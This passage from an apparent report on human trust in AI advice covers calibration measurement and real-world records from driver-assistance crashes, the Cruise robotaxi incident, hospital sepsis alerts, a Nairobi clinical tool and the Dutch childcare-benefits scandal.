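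Two of the four studies also show why feedback and explanations may not have caused the improvement. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was about as accurate as the participants, which makes it easier for a pair to beat both members. On beer reviews, pairs did so just as well without highlighted words as with them. Participants in the other study, by Yasmeen Alufaisan and colleagues, received feedback, but Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations had a more harmful effect there than in any other study in their collection. To show that explanations help people who get feedback, researchers would need to randomly assign people to feedback alone or feedback with explanations.

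The re-analysis weakens the claim that explanations cannot calibrate trust, because most of the evidence for it comes from people who had no way to tell which explanations to believe. Jessica Hullman and colleagues make a related objection, that in some of these experiments even a perfectly rational participant could not have identified the right answer. Training may matter for the same reason. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) argues that synergy depends mainly on how people combine their judgment with the AI's, not on how accurate each is alone, and that users therefore need training in when to defer.

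Feedback is harder to provide at work than in an experiment. A lender may wait years to find out whether approved borrowers repay, and a loan officer who upholds a mistaken refusal gets no sign of the mistake. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants the model would refuse and show the officers how those loans turned out, but it would have to accept some extra defaults.

### Measuring calibration across studies

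A meta-analysis of calibration would need records of whether the AI's advice was right in each case and of the person's answers before and after seeing it. From these records, researchers could calculate how often people accepted right and wrong advice, with and without explanations. They could then pool the change in d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong.

In the earlier example of a hundred decisions, d′ fell when explanations only raised trust, although the number of correct answers did not change. *Beyond AI advice* came closest to such an analysis and found no clear overall change in the ability that d′ measures across 16 conditions with explanations.

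Some older studies could be reused even without records of each case. Suppose a task has only two possible answers and the AI is wrong in E cases. If people end up agreeing with the AI in G cases and are right in A cases, then

right outputs accepted = (G + A − E) / 2

wrong outputs accepted = (G − A + E) / 2

For the first row of the hundred decisions, G is 82, A is 78 and E is 20, which gives the 70 and 12 in the table. The method fails when there are more than two answers, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. It also needs figures that researchers often leave out. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy but only 8 reported how often people agreed with the AI.

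A single score that combines correct acceptances and correct rejections of AI advice is not enough to show whether people recognise the AI's mistakes, even if researchers call it appropriate reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which such a score rose from 61.8% with a plain recommendation to 66.9% with more detailed advice and explanations. The score rose because people accepted more of the advice, not because they had become better at recognising mistakes. The AI was right in 75% of cases, so someone who accepted everything would have scored 75%.

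Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. In the car-price experiment by Matschak and colleagues, participants who perceived more transparency tended to accept less of the wrong advice when trust was held constant. However, they also tended to have more trust, which was associated with accepting more of the wrong advice. A meta-analysis that used only the total effect would miss both effects.

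The data would have to include many more wrong outputs than a typical study provides. With 30 cases and an AI that is right 90% of the time, each participant sees only three mistakes, too few to measure how well one person detects them. Researchers would have to combine participants' records, which they can do only if the original teams share them. They would also need to record whether people got feedback and whether each explanation was faithful. Asking people to answer before they see the advice may change how much they rely on it, as Spillner and colleagues found, so some studies should estimate unaided accuracy from a separate group.

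## Records of systems in use

Most experiments end within about an hour, but people who use a system every day have months to learn when it fails, and a mistake can kill someone or leave a family without income. Records of everyday use are harder to interpret than experiments. People mostly choose whether to use a system, so its users may differ from non-users in ways that also affect the results. Investigators can usually establish what a system and its user did, but they often have to infer what the user believed.

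### Driver assistance

A car with partial automation steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over whenever the system can't handle a situation. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using a hands-free system called BlueCruise ran into stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, and three people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated both crashes. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), states that neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered away.

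In the owner's manual, Ford tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times and warns that the car may not detect vehicles without tail lights at night. But Ford doesn't mention there that it designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. It did so because, at long range, the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a vehicle and cause the car to brake for no reason.

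The driver in the first crash, in San Antonio, had bought his car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. BlueCruise warned him twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. In the last five seconds he looked mostly at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. His final glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds, which was enough to restart the system's five-second countdown to a warning, and the car recorded him as attentive until it crashed.

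The records show the driver's glances and the warnings, but not how much he trusted the automation. The NTSB inferred from his behaviour and his familiarity with the car that he relied on it too much. He told Ford he had definitely been paying attention, and declined through his lawyer to speak to investigators. The NTSB also concluded that he understood the system's limitations. But nobody established whether he knew that the cruise control would not respond to a stopped car at 75 mph, and he couldn't have learned it from the manual. Even if he had known, he might not have looked up more often.

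The second crash, in Philadelphia, is weaker evidence about trust. The driver was driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, with an estimated blood alcohol level about twice the legal limit. She was apparently holding a phone in front of her, so the monitoring camera registered her eyes as on the road. The NTSB blamed overreliance for this crash too, but alcohol and the phone could explain it regardless of how much she trusted the car.

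Drivers' accounts can also mislead. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the NTSB found he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

Surveys give more direct evidence of what owners believe. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed 604 people who regularly used one of three systems. None of the systems makes a car self-driving, but 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as if it were. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated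 vehicles as self-driving*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), suggests that the name "Assist" may have helped Nissan's users understand their role. But the three groups of owners also differed in age and sex, so the gap may not be due to the names.

Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022) reports that about 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users had been locked out of the system at some point. Both systems switch off and will not restart when a driver ignores warnings to pay attention.

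Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how habits develop by lending Teslas to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road, far more explanation than most buyers get. Over the next month, cameras recorded where the drivers looked and what they did with their hands.

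The drivers covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, or roughly one every three miles. Around half of the reminders came while the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before they needed to nudge the wheel, and they spent more time looking away and doing other things around the time of the reminders. A manufacturer that counted only the stronger warnings would wrongly conclude that drivers had become more careful.

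A similar trial with 29 drivers of a Volvo had less uniform results. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, while the third was highly distracted from the start. The third group was distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier Volvo trial in which lapses such as looking away or letting go of the wheel became over twice as likely over a month.

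There is some evidence on the other side. AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* includes test sessions in which drivers had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it. This may mean that they paid more attention to the road, or that supervising a car is tiring. System design may also matter. In a survey of 1,260 owners, IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found sizable differences in willingness to intervene, possibly because some systems switch off whenever the driver steers and are a nuisance to restart.

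On balance, reliance in these trials grew with uneventful experience, despite the initial training. Such experience is a poor guide to rare failures. If a system missed a serious hazard once every 20,000 miles on average, a driver who had covered 12,000 miles, as the San Antonio driver had, would have a 55% chance of never having seen a miss. Even a failure might not have a lasting effect on trust. In the simulator study *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), trust fell after a failure and then fully recovered.

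Drivers can't look up how often partial automation fails. US manufacturers must report serious crashes involving it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but only once they learn of them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). By December 2025, Ford had reported 35 crashes. Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, so much of the gap is probably due to Tesla learning of more of its crashes. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database is likely to be incomplete. It also cited a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in which cars with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars with only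 collision warnings and automatic braking.

### A driverless taxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the taxi pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

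Earlier that year, Cruise had reported that its cars had fewer than half as many collisions as comparable human drivers over their first million driverless miles. One crash barely changes that rate. The rate also doesn't measure what a car does after it hits someone, which was the part of the crash that Cruise failed to explain to the authorities.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, before they met the regulators. The employees planned to let officials see the dragging for themselves in the full video. Connection problems interfered with the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA and showed journalists a video that ended before it.

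California's Department of Motor Vehicles let Cruise keep operating for three weeks, then suspended its driverless permits on 24 October after learning about the dragging. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The missing information therefore mattered to the decision, but the record does not show whether officials reacted more to the dragging or to the omission. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

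The wider public seems to have reacted much less. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of US drivers afraid of self-driving cars rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023 (Automotive Fleet), but the 2023 survey came out months before the crash. The share was 66% in 2024 and 61% in January 2025 (FI Showroom, *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 2025). With about 1,000 respondents, the two-point drop from 2023 to 2024 could be chance, so these figures contain no sign that the crash made people more afraid. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with robotaxis declined over a longer period. Most respondents in national surveys have probably never ridden in one, so their answers can't reflect much experience of how well the cars drive.

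Operators now publish more, though unevenly. Waymo, the largest US operator, releases its mileage and crash counts and compares them with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. Outsiders can check part of this because NHTSA's public database includes descriptions of Waymo's crashes. Tesla started a robotaxi service in June 2025. That year it had NHTSA withhold the descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information, so readers of the database could count Tesla's crashes but couldn't tell what the cars had done.

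Even with Waymo's figures, regulators might miss an omission like Cruise's, because the operator still writes the description. They would need the car's own recordings to check it.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, which supplies medical records software to many US hospitals, sells a model that continuously scores patients for their risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Epic gave hospitals accuracy figures of 0.76 to 0.83. These figures are the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

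In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues checked these figures at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an accuracy of 0.63. The results below are for 38,455 hospital stays, with an alert threshold in the range that Epic recommended.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
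| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it. Many correct alerts were of little use because staff had already started treatment in good time. There were only 183 stays in which the model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. A doctor who responded to every alert would therefore have examined about 38 patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

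Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, and in 2022 it began advising customers to train it on their own patients' data. The definition of sepsis also affects the result, so the lower figure doesn't prove that Epic miscalculated. But a more basic problem is that the model seems to have drawn much of its apparent skill from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. In a later study at Michigan, published in 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that accuracy was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and about 0.5 when they counted only those from before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection.

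Wong and colleagues measured the alerts but not how staff responded to them. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) recorded staff responses in a randomised trial at the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland. They switched on Epic's alert for some emergency patients and not for others, and had pharmacists as well as doctors respond to it. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. So a mediocre alert can still be useful if someone is responsible for acting on it. The trial doesn't show whether staff could tell right alerts from wrong ones.

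Johns Hopkins University collected better evidence on this with a different sepsis model, introduced at five hospitals. Clinicians had to confirm or dismiss each alert on a page that showed why the system had flagged the patient. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry et al., 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Out of every 100 alerts, they therefore confirmed about 34, dismissed or left undecided 55, and did not evaluate 11, so they were not accepting alerts blindly.

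Clinicians who had dealt with the system's alerts before were more likely to confirm an alert for a patient who really had sepsis. Experience may have taught them when to believe the system, but clinicians who liked it may also have used it more. In a separate study, Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians, who said they built trust through experience, colleagues' endorsement and evidence that the system worked, without needing to understand the model in depth. Suchi Saria, who led the research, also founded a company that sells the system, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

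A newer record comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. In 2025, Penda tested a tool based on an OpenAI language model. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and gives a green, yellow or red rating, with written reasons for any concern. Clinicians can ignore the tool. Robert Korom and colleagues, from Penda and OpenAI, describe the results for 39,849 visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025).

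At first, clinicians with the tool left 35% to 40% of red ratings unresolved at the end of a visit. The share was about the same for clinicians without it, whose notes the software rated but who didn't see the ratings. Penda then coached its staff, tracked how they used the tool and had respected colleagues promote it, and the share fell to about 20%. The tool had given reasons from the beginning, so reasons alone were apparently not enough to change what clinicians did.

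A falling override rate does not show that care improved, since clinicians could simply have become more obedient. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool, so following it more often seems to have been justified on the whole. Korom and colleagues do not separate correct red ratings from incorrect ones in these figures, so it is unclear how often clinicians deferred to an incorrect rating.

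### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

A parent accused of fraud is far less able than a doctor to test a system's output. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit claims by their risk of being incorrect, and sent those with the highest scores to officials for review. One of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no information about why a claim had a high score.

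Parents learned even less, and many never found out what they had supposedly done wrong. Some who asked for their files received pages that the tax authority had blacked out. The authority could demand a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or partly unpaid fees. Tens of thousands of families got into debt, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and later that year the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for illegal and discriminatory use of data on nationality.

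Nobody has established how accurate the model was. The authority's results could not have shown this, because officials who mostly investigate high-scoring claims will find most errors there, and a model that learns from those results will appear accurate. It is also uncertain how many families were harmed because of a high score, since many came under suspicion in other ways, for example when the authority investigated everyone who used a particular childcare agency.

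Officials may have trusted the computer too much, but the parliamentary inquiry of December 2020 also blamed legislators and judges, who had supported the rule that a family could lose its entire childcare benefit over one mistake. An official who doubted a score would still have had to apply that rule after finding a missing signature. If reasons had been given for the scores, parents and their lawyers could have discovered years earlier that nationality counted against the parents.

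In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The authority changed course only after parents, journalists and members of parliament had pressed it for years. Explanations and knowledge of the errors were not enough to change the authority's behaviour, because the people harmed by the errors had no power to correct them.

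Amsterdam later tried to avoid these faults in a model for checking welfare applications. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that the city chose an interpretable model with 15 inputs, left out nationality, and consulted outside experts and welfare recipients. In tests, the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers adjusted it. In a trial on real applications, the new version wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often instead, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, so the city abandoned it. Although everyone involved could see how the model worked, the city needed the trial to learn that it didn't work well enough.
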